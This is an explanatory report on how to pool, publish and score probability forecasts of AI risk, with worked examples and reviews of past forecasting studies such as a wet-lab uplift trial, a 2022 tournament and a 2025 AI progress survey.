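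The median is safer when some answers may be careless or strategic, because one person can't move it far by exaggerating. But it can hide the views of a well-informed minority. If six of ten forecasters answer 1% and the other four answer 50% because they have seen an alarming test result, the median is 1%.

The geometric mean of odds is defensible when every forecaster has thought carefully about very small numbers. In the second row, one person's change from one in a thousand to one in a million cuts the pooled figure to a tenth. An answer of 0%, even one rounded down from 0.3%, would make the pooled figure zero whatever everyone else said.

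The rule uses odds because the geometric means of probabilities may not add up to 100%. In an example from *Aggregating forecasts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Alice forecasts an 80% chance of rain and Bob forecasts 99%. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 89.0% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which add up to only 93.5%. Their odds of rain are 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, and the geometric mean of those odds gives 95.2% for rain and 4.8% for no rain.

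Another advantage of this rule is that forecasters get the same result whether they revise their estimates for new evidence before or after pooling them. Suppose a test result is five times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. With the geometric mean of odds, the three forecasters' pooled estimate is 4.9% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, revising first gives 13.7% and pooling first gives 16.1%, so the published figure would depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

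Another argument for geometric pooling comes from Bayes' rule. An ideal reasoner would treat other people's opinions as evidence and use Bayes' rule to revise her own, as Ana and Ben did in the example of Aumann's theorem. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) asked whether a pooling formula can reproduce her answer. If everyone starts from the same prior, a weighted mean can't do so except in trivial cases, but geometric pooling can, and under certain assumptions it is equivalent to Bayesian updating. This is a good reason to prefer geometric pooling when forecasters share a prior and differ in what they have learned, but a weak reason to use it to combine the forecasts of the skeptics and concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, who differed mainly in their starting points.

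Forecasts of dates need extra care. If one forecaster is sure that an AI system will pass a test in 2027 and another is sure it will do so in 2031, averaging the dates gives 2029, a year that both rule out. Averaging their probabilities for each year gives a 50% chance of 2027 and a 50% chance of 2031, which shows the disagreement.

### Extremizing

Some organizers push the pooled probability further toward 0 or 100%, a step called extremizing. The usual formula raises the pooled odds to a power:

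O* = O^a, with a greater than 1

Combining estimates can help because each person may hold a different piece of the evidence. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of teaching slides, argues that if three forecasters each give 75%, the best group forecast is probably higher than 75%. If all three began at even odds and each then learned something that made the event three times as likely as not, the best group forecast depends on whether they learned the same thing.

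| What the three forecasters learned | Combined odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three read the same report | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Two read the same report, and one has separate evidence | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Each has separate evidence | 27 to 1 | 96% |

In the first case, extremizing would count one report three times. AI risk forecasters are often in a similar position, because they read the same system cards, METR charts and published estimates. The four language models behind the Automated AI Risk Outlook come from two developers and were presumably trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among four people who investigated separately.

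For rare events, the usual formula has a worse problem, which is that it can move the pooled estimate in the wrong direction. The formula raises the pooled odds to a power, and Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that powers between about 1.2 and 3.9 worked best in practice. If three forecasters each give a catastrophe a 1% chance, a power of 2.5 lowers the pooled estimate to about 1 in 97,500. That would make sense if the forecasters had begun near 50% and had each found separate evidence that the event was unlikely. But if they had all begun at 0.1%, and each had found separate evidence that raised their estimate to 1%, the pooled estimate should go up. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about 10, so all three together multiply them by about 1,000, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 51%.

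The formula therefore needs the forecasters' starting odds, o₀:

O* = o₀ × (O ÷ o₀)^a

The extremizing factor a should be 1 if the forecasters share all their evidence, and should equal the number of forecasters if their evidence is entirely separate. An organizer who doesn't know what probabilities the forecasters started from and how much evidence they share shouldn't extremize, because the same three answers of 1% could justify a combined estimate anywhere from a tiny risk to an even chance.

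A past record of underconfidence is a better justification. If events that a group gave a 70% chance happened 85% of the time, its next 70% forecast should probably be higher. But a group's calibration can change. Metaculus forecasts seem to have been underconfident before about 2020 and less so afterwards, so a correction fitted to the early years would have become too strong.

### Cooke's method

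All the rules so far give every forecaster the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organizer asks the experts about perhaps ten quantities in their field whose true values the organizer knows or will soon learn. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. If an expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the expert's 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

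The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from these shares at least as much by chance:

C = 1 − F(2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ qᵢ))

Here N is the number of test questions, sᵢ are the observed shares, and qᵢ are the expected shares of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard tool for judging whether a deviation is larger than chance would explain.

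Take two invented experts who each answered ten questions:

| | Below the 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B was badly overconfident, since B's ranges should have contained nine of the ten true values but contained only four. Cooke weights each expert by their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. If A and B had equally narrow ranges and both passed the cut-off, A would get almost 400 times as much weight as B. The group's forecast is the weighted mean of the experts' distributions.

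Researchers disagree about whether Cooke's weights beat equal weights. Testing his weights on the same questions used to set them gives them an unfair advantage, and Robert Clemen found no clear improvement in 2008 when he tested them on questions he had held back. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) later examined 33 professional studies. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when tested on the questions used to set them, and in 26 when set with 80% of the questions and tested on the rest. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 26 out of 33 would happen about once in a thousand times.

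This is fairly strong evidence, even though Cooke was testing his own method. But the gain came from narrower ranges, which were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, and the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated on the held-back questions. That may suit a company that wants a sharp estimate of next year's losses, but a regulator who needs to know how bad things could get should be more cautious, because a range that is too narrow leaves out the surprises she has to prepare for.

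Applying the method to AI risk requires good test questions. An organizer could ask about cybercrime losses that the FBI has not yet published, or a new model's score on a fixed test. The resulting weights would be useful for similar forecasts about the next year or two, but not for estimates of extinction.

### The European forecasting exercise

The European Union's AI Office has considered collecting and combining developers' own estimates. The office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which brings together companies that have signed the Code of Practice. At a taskforce meeting on March 27, 2026, the office discussed a plan with the Forecasting Research Institute under which developers would answer questions about risk, perhaps twice a year, and the organizers would anonymize and aggregate the answers.

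It is unclear what has happened to the plan since. *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, a summary of the taskforce's July 17 meeting by the civil society project CADE, doesn't mention the forecasting exercise. It does mention an update on "ongoing initiatives" near the end of the meeting, which may have covered the exercise.

The Code already requires timeline estimates, but they can come in any format and may never become public. The plan would improve on this, since a regular exercise could ask everyone the same questions in the same form and publish at least a summary.

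Companies could answer more candidly if they were anonymous, since they have reasons not to tell rivals or customers that they expect to build a dangerous model soon. But anonymity is hard to guarantee with so few participants. The European Commission lists 22 signatories of the safety chapter, and many of them don't build the most advanced models. If five developers take part and the organizers publish a mean of 22%, the one that answered 80% can work out that its rivals averaged 7.5%. Publishing the median would reveal less. The companies might also worry about the AI Office, which oversees them, so it would help if the institute collected the answers and withheld the companies' names from the Office.

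Two rounds a year may be too few. OpenAI publicly warned about the High threshold in cybersecurity only 79 days before it treated a model as High. With rounds six months apart, a warning period of that length could fall entirely between them. The organizers could ask developers to submit a new estimate between rounds whenever theirs changes by more than an agreed amount.

### Five developers, five events

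Combining estimates could also produce a badly misleading number. Suppose the organizers ask five developers how likely they are to have a model above their current highest tier within a year, and the answers are 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. The median is 10%, the mean is 22%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 14%. A minister who read any of these would probably conclude that no developer is likely to reach a higher tier within the year, even though one put its own chance at 80%.

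At least one developer will very probably reach it. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance that none does is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 14.6%, so the chance that at least one does is about 85%.

The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, since the developers buy similar chips and copy each other's methods. At the extreme, the developer that gave 80% would succeed whenever any other did, and the chance that at least one reaches the tier would be 80%. It can't be lower, because that developer alone has an 80% chance.

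| Developers above the next tier within a year | If independent | If as dependent as possible |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 85% | 80% |
| At least two | 22% | 10% |
| All five | 0.002% | 5% |

The correlation between the developers' outcomes hardly affects the first row, but it changes the last by a factor of 2,500. An AI Office can ignore the correlation if it only wants to know whether it will need inspectors at all, but not if it has to be ready to inspect five companies at once.

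The outcomes could also be linked in the opposite direction, for example if the first developer to cross led governments to stop the others. The chance that at least one crosses could then, in principle, be as high as 100%, because the five probabilities add up to 110%. That sum also means that the expected number of developers that cross is 1.1, however their outcomes are linked.

The median fails here because the five estimates concern five different events. Each developer forecast its own models, so all five could accept every estimate, including the 80%. Extremizing would make the mistake worse, since a power of 2 would turn the geometric mean of 14% into less than 3%.

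The median can also hide a change between rounds. If the fifth developer had answered 10% six months earlier, the median would have been 10% then too, but the chance that at least one developer crosses would since have risen from 34% to 85%, assuming independence.

Even the 85% is hard to interpret if each company defines its own tiers. One developer's next tier might cover models that help a novice hacker, while another's might cover models that attack well-defended systems by themselves. The organizers should define the level of ability themselves before they combine any estimates.

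The organizers could also ask every developer whether any signatory will have a model that passes this test within a year. Pooling would then at least combine answers to the same question, but it could still lose the most important information, because each developer knows much more about its own models than about its rivals'. The developer that gave itself an 80% chance of success might answer 85%, while the others, unaware of its progress, answer between 35% and 40%. The median would be at most 40%, even though one participant, with inside knowledge, puts the chance at 80% or more. The organizers should therefore ask both questions and compare the pooled answer with the highest estimate that any developer gives for itself. If the pooled answer is lower, either that developer is too optimistic about its own progress or the others need to know that somebody is further ahead than they think.

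### How readers combine forecasts

If the publisher prints the estimates side by side, readers will combine them themselves. Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig studied how people do this in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2022), across eight studies with 7,334 participants. When two advisers each gave a number, such as 60%, people usually settled near the average. When both advisers said that an event was "likely", people were more inclined to conclude that it was "very likely", as though the second opinion added to the first. The effect also appeared with words for probabilities below 50%, with both real and hypothetical events, and whether people saw the forecasts together or in sequence. It also affected consumer decisions based on the forecasts.

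Readers tend to average forecasts given as numbers, even when the forecasters had separate evidence that would justify a more extreme conclusion. When the forecasts are given in words, readers tend to draw a more extreme conclusion than the individual forecasts, often without knowing whether the evidence was separate. Either habit can be right, but a publisher can correct for both by stating how much evidence the forecasters shared.

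Reading several ratings of "low" as "very low" is particularly dangerous when the ratings cover different companies' models. Suppose five developers each rate the risk of a serious accident with their own models as "low". A reader who treats these as five opinions about one risk may conclude that the risk is very low. But each company adds its own chance of an accident. If "low" means 2% and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%, nearly five times the risk from one company.

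Michael Smithson found in *Conflict Aversion* (1999) that people prefer sources who give vague messages that agree to sources who give precise messages that conflict, even when both sets of messages are equally informative. His participants also tended to trust the conflicting sources less. Readers of a report on AI risk would probably feel more comfortable with two experts who both say "between 2% and 10%" than with one who says 2% and another who says 10%.

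This gives a panel an incentive to appear united by agreeing on a wide range. That range would conceal whether every member is unsure or whether half are confident the risk is low and half are confident it is high. In the second case, a crux might show which side to believe. A publisher can keep that information and lose less of readers' trust by explaining next to the numbers why the members disagree, for example: "The two experts agree about what the model can do. The one who says 10% expects criminals to obtain a copy."

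### Choosing what to publish

Pooling is appropriate when the estimates concern the same event, period and condition, and no forecaster is known to have much better evidence than the rest. The publisher should choose the pooling rule before seeing the answers, because choosing afterwards would let them pick the result they prefer. The median is a sensible default for most panels because it is easy to explain and hard to manipulate. The mean is better for calculating expected losses if the people who gave high answers have serious reasons for them. The geometric mean of odds is better when the forecasters are experienced and careful with small probabilities.

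The publisher should print the spread beside the pooled figure whenever a reasonable reader might act differently on the high answers than on the low ones. In the earlier example, a developer should pay for extra safeguards if the probability of a dangerous ability is above 1%. If its three advisers answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the mean of 3.7% is well above that limit, the geometric figure of 1.03% is barely above it, and the median is exactly at it. The decision would depend on the choice of formula, so the developer needs to see all three answers. If the answers were 3%, 4% and 6%, every formula would give a figure well above 1%, and one pooled figure would be enough for this decision.

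If the estimates concern different events, as with the five developers, the publisher shouldn't pool them. It should print each estimate, the chance that at least one of the events happens, and the assumption about how the events are linked.

Dissenters deserve a separate mention when they may know something that the others don't, or when their estimate would change the decision if they were right. The publisher should give their number, their reasons and the kind of evidence they have. Naming them helps readers who can check their past forecasts or need to allow for their interests, but a forecaster who expects to be named may move her answer toward everyone else's. The publisher should therefore name only forecasters who consented before answering. If the exercise promised anonymity, the publisher can describe the dissenter by her access to evidence, as in "one participant, who has tested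 an unreleased model, answered 80%". If only five developers took part, even that description could identify the company, so the organizers should agree on the wording with the company first.

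## Scoring estimates after the outcome is known

Once a forecasting question has resolved, a scoring rule turns the probability and the outcome into a grade. The two most common rules for events that either happen or don't are the Brier score, which began as a way of grading weather forecasts in 1950, and the logarithmic score. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event, the rules are:

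Brier score = (1 − p)² if the event happens, and p² if it doesn't

logarithmic score = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Zero is a perfect score under both rules, and higher scores are worse. Some authors reverse the signs, so readers should check whether higher or lower scores are better in each table. A forecaster's record is her average score over many questions.

Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment in 2 of 10 trials. Before each trial, one forecaster had given a 10% chance of a breakout, another 20% and a third 30%.

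| Forecast for every trial | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (2 × 0.81 + 8 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.17 | (2 × 2.303 + 8 × 0.105) ÷ 10 = 0.545 |
| 20% | (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) ÷ 10 = 0.16 | (2 × 1.609 + 8 × 0.223) ÷ 10 = 0.500 |
| 30% | (2 × 0.49 + 8 × 0.09) ÷ 10 = 0.17 | (2 × 1.204 + 8 × 0.357) ÷ 10 = 0.526 |

The forecasts of 10% and 30% tie on the Brier score because both are ten percentage points from the observed rate. The 30% forecast does better on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes giving a low probability to something that happens. The penalty for each breakout is 2.3 for the 10% forecast and 1.2 for the 30% forecast.

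Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that two scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even after unlimited questions. An organizer should therefore choose the rule before seeing the outcomes, based on which errors would do the most damage. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, so a forecaster's averages on the two sites aren't comparable.

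The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters most for rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that the Brier score favors a forecast of 0% over any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true yearly chance of an accident is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 0% will, on average, score better than one who says 0.3%. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster who said 0% receives an infinite penalty if the accident happens. The logarithmic score is therefore better when the worst mistake is to dismiss a real danger. However, a single surprise can dominate a forecaster's record under it. Giving 0.01% to an event that happens incurs a penalty of 9.2, about the same as answering 50% to 13 questions.

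### What makes a rule honest

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't improve her expected score by reporting something other than what she believes. It is strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines the term, if every other report would give her a worse expected score. The Brier score passes this test. If she believes that the probability is q but reports p, she should expect a score of

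q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if she reports p = q. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper.

*Forecasting* (2020) lists the linear score among the improper scoring rules still in common use. This score is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she says 100% instead, she can expect 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Another popular but improper rule is the skill score, the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on that of a simple baseline. An organizer who wants to compare a forecaster with a baseline can subtract one Brier score from the other, which preserves the incentive to be honest.

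Scoring a forecaster by how often she was on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper. She has no reason to lie under this rule, but also no reason to distinguish 1% from 45%.

Even a strictly proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants the best average score. If an organizer gives a single prize to the best of 100 forecasters, a forecaster who wants to win may do better by exaggerating, since extreme forecasts raise her chance of finishing first, though also of finishing last.

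Forecasters also score better when they distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Both forecasters in the earlier example are calibrated, but Ana has a Brier score of 0.16, while Ben, who answered 50% every time, has a worse score of 0.25.

When forecasters are compared on only a few questions, the worse one can easily score better. If every event in a set has a true probability of 20%, a forecaster who always says 20% will score worse than one who always says 10% in about 38% of ten-question sets. The first forecaster would need about 170 independent questions to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

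### Scoring percentiles and ranges

Many forecasts about AI concern quantities, such as a test score or a success rate, and forecasters often give them as percentiles. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) gives the standard rule for these. If τ is the percentile as a fraction, q is the forecaster's value for it and y is the result:

quantile score = 2(1 − τ)(q − y) if the result is at or below q, and 2τ(y − q) if it is above

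If a forecaster's 90th percentile for a success rate is 40% and the result is 5%, her penalty is 2 × 0.1 × 35 = 7. If the result is 75%, also 35 points away, her penalty is 2 × 0.9 × 35 = 63. The penalty per point is nine times as large for results above her 90th percentile as for results below it, so she does best by reporting the value she thinks the result has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. For a median, the penalty equals the distance from the result in either direction. Averaging this penalty over all percentiles gives the continuous ranked probability score, which meteorologists use widely.

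An organizer can grade a range by adding its width to a penalty for missing. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the result falls outside. If a success rate turns out to be 5.2%, three forecasters would score as follows:

| 80% range | Score |
|---|---|
| 5% to 30% | 25 |
| 10% to 40% | 30 + 10 × 4.8 = 78 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 |

Counting only how many ranges contain the result would give full marks to a forecaster whose ranges are too wide to be informative. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of language models' numerical forecasts, therefore uses an interval score, which penalizes wide ranges as well as misses. It applies the score to logarithms, because otherwise a question about billions of dollars would affect the overall score far more than one about a few percentage points.

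### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The most detailed public comparison between forecasts of a dangerous AI capability and a measured result comes from a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work involved in constructing a virus. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

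The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) and four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) succeeded.

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters to predict these success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the medians:

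| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Chance can't easily explain the overestimate for the group with AI. If each novice had a 16% chance of success, as the median superforecaster predicted, four or fewer successes among 77 would happen in only about one in 280 trials. The forecast for the group without AI was much less clearly wrong. If the true rate were 12%, five or fewer successes among 76 would happen about 9% of the time.

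The evidence that superforecasters are better at this than specialists is weak. Parry and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the differences between the groups. For success with AI, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really alike) was 0.065 for virologists against everyone else and 0.239 for superforecasters against all the experts. For success without AI, the p-values were 0.179 and 0.727. None is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the samples at random, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws. They call the order robust, but it could have differed in almost a quarter of the draws.

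All 77 people forecast the same trial, so their errors had a common cause. If 30 of the novices with AI had succeeded, the virologists would have looked like the best forecasters.

The forecasters' error about how much AI helps is less certain than their error about how many people would succeed. The medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, or by 2 for the superforecasters and 1.3 for the virologists. Hong and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.79, but their 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 because so few people finished. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances. The virologists' ratio was closest to the measured one, although dividing one group median by another only roughly indicates what the group's members believed.

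Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of them completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of those without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

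The models date from mid-2025, so the trial is poor evidence of what a novice could do with the much stronger models of late 2026. After seeing the results, the forecasters also predicted how repeats of the trial would turn out. Their median forecast for success with AI was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. This range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, not how precisely anyone can predict the result. In a group of 77, the success rate would fall within that range only if exactly five people succeeded, which would happen about 18% of the time even if the true rate were 7%.

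Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

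The 15 people who predicted the trial best, judged by a quantile score over 12 questions, lowered their estimates of outbreak risk from 0.18% to 0.10%. This is only slight evidence that the risk is lower, because people who are good at predicting a laboratory trial may not be good at predicting an attack or accident. The forecasters saw some connection between trial results and outbreak risk. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%.

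### The 2025 study of biological risk

An earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, found the opposite error. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments.

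Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists only after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio then tested virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, more than five years ahead of the median forecast. AI had probably also met a second condition in the study, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

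A median date after 2030 means only that the typical participant gave the event less than a 50% chance of happening by 2030. A participant who gave April 2025 a 20% chance would have made a much smaller error than one who gave it 0.1%, but the median alone doesn't show this difference. A fair score would require each participant's probabilities for each year.

Once o3 met the condition, an expert who stood by the conditional estimate and changed nothing else should have moved to about 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed forecasters for the laboratory trial, in August 2025 or later, they gave 0.3%, even though their definition of an outbreak also included purely economic damage. They were a different panel, so the lower figure doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. It does suggest that people adjusted their estimates much less in response to the test result than the conditional estimate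 implied.

The two panels' risk estimates were closer when the question was about practical help. The experts in the earlier study gave a yearly risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The forecasters for the trial gave 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded at the trial's core tasks. The conditions differ, but both describe what people can do in a laboratory. The earlier panel may have taken a high score on the written test as a sign that AI would soon provide such help, which the trial gives some reason to doubt.

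Benchmark results came sooner than forecasters expected, but models gave novices less practical help in mid-2025 than forecasters expected. No single correction would fix both errors. A forecaster who had learned from the virology test to expect faster progress, and had raised her forecast for the trial, would have scored worse. She needs to keep separate records for her forecasts of model scores and her forecasts of what people accomplish with the models.

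The median expert in the earlier study also thought that if half of non-experts could make influenza virus, two safeguards together would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. The safeguards were protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Nobody can score that estimate, because it depends on conditions that haven't been met.

### The 2022 tournament

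Forecasts of other benchmarks were also too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the 172 questions from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Four of these concerned AI performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

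| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

With each outcome treated as a yes-or-no event, the average logarithmic score is 1.55 for the experts and 2.60 for the superforecasters. The four results aren't independent, though, since general progress in AI contributed to all of them. Scoring forecasts only on events that happened also favors forecasters who give higher probabilities.

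Over all 38 questions, which included biological weapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups expected far more progress than occurred in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so neither was simply pessimistic about technology. On AI, the superforecasters gave lower estimates than the experts in both the tournament and the laboratory trial. This made them less accurate than the experts on the benchmarks but more accurate on the trial, so their better result on the trial may owe more to a general expectation of slow change than to insight about laboratories.

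Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A published track record should include such baselines, because an excellent score may only mean that the questions were easy.

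The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, a much larger gain than that from choosing between experts and superforecasters. But even the median did not clearly beat the formula that extended trends. The record supports combining forecasts that answer the same question, but also suggests that a forecaster should start from the trend and explain any departure from it.

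Long-range forecasts take years to produce a track record. Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and that only 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Early results come mostly from questions with short deadlines, so a forecaster who is good at predicting the next six months may look more reliable at long range than she is.

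### AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began a survey on what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers of the survey's 421 participants with what happened. Some participants also gave an 80% range with their answers. Most participants were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

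| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
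| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecast was close on most benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench, the only one that directly measured a dangerous ability. Epoch AI attributes the low Cybench forecast partly to forecasters who ignored the trend and partly to those who thought developers would avoid publishing alarming scores. The second group confused a model's ability with what its developer would disclose.

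The near-perfect median for FrontierMath partly reflects luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best known score from 2% to about 24%. The median before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. The published figure of 40% combines forecasts from before and after the announcement, so it doesn't represent the group's forecast on any one date.

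About 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%. This doesn't show that the participants were well calibrated, because hundreds of ranges were tested against only seven outcomes. If the companies had earned $16 billion instead of $30.4 billion, the same forecasts would have had much better coverage on that question. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, and the coverage figure may not include the correction.

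The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels during 2025.

| Risk area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | None |

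The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill. But the scores also don't support Epoch AI's description of the cybersecurity and autonomy forecasts as correct, since those forecasts gave probabilities of 60% and 65%, only slightly above 50%.

Epoch AI takes the biological result as a sign that forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. But the "yes" depended on OpenAI's own classification, and when OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology, it did so as a precaution. Epoch AI also cites, as support, a study that found experts "drastically underestimating uplift", apparently the institute's 2025 biorisk study. That study checked the models' scores on a written test, not whether novices with AI did better in a laboratory. The trial doesn't settle the question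 either, because it ended before the release of GPT-5.2, the model Epoch AI names as having met the threshold.

Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the research benchmarks about as well as those who expected such machines later. Near-term scores therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's long-term view. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was likewise almost unrelated to people's estimates of existential risk.

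The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI models on questions drawn from public data and from forecasting platforms. In 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list for the data questions, and one AI system also outranked them on the platform questions. These results are a good reason to take such models seriously on ordinary short-term questions. They are much weaker support for the models' estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2050 in the Automated AI Risk Outlook, because no resolved question resembles such a catastrophe.

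### Developers' own records

No developer appears to have published a score for its own past risk statements. The closest examples are reviews and corrections, which a company can make without checking how often its forecasts came true. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy is to include reviews of past decisions in its Risk Reports, and the February report has a section reviewing the company's safety roadmap and its past decisions about developing and releasing models. In August, Anthropic also corrected its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons.

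Individual forecasters already grade themselves in public. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey, did so on the blog Planned Obsolescence once the outcomes were known. The AI Futures Project helped analyze the 2025 results and found comparing forecasts with outcomes useful enough to help launch a new survey for 2026, as it explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Developers have made few statements specific enough to score. OpenAI predicted that models would reach its High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future" but gave no probability or date. If a developer or its critics turned "very low" into a number after the outcome was known, they could choose one that made the estimate look good or bad.

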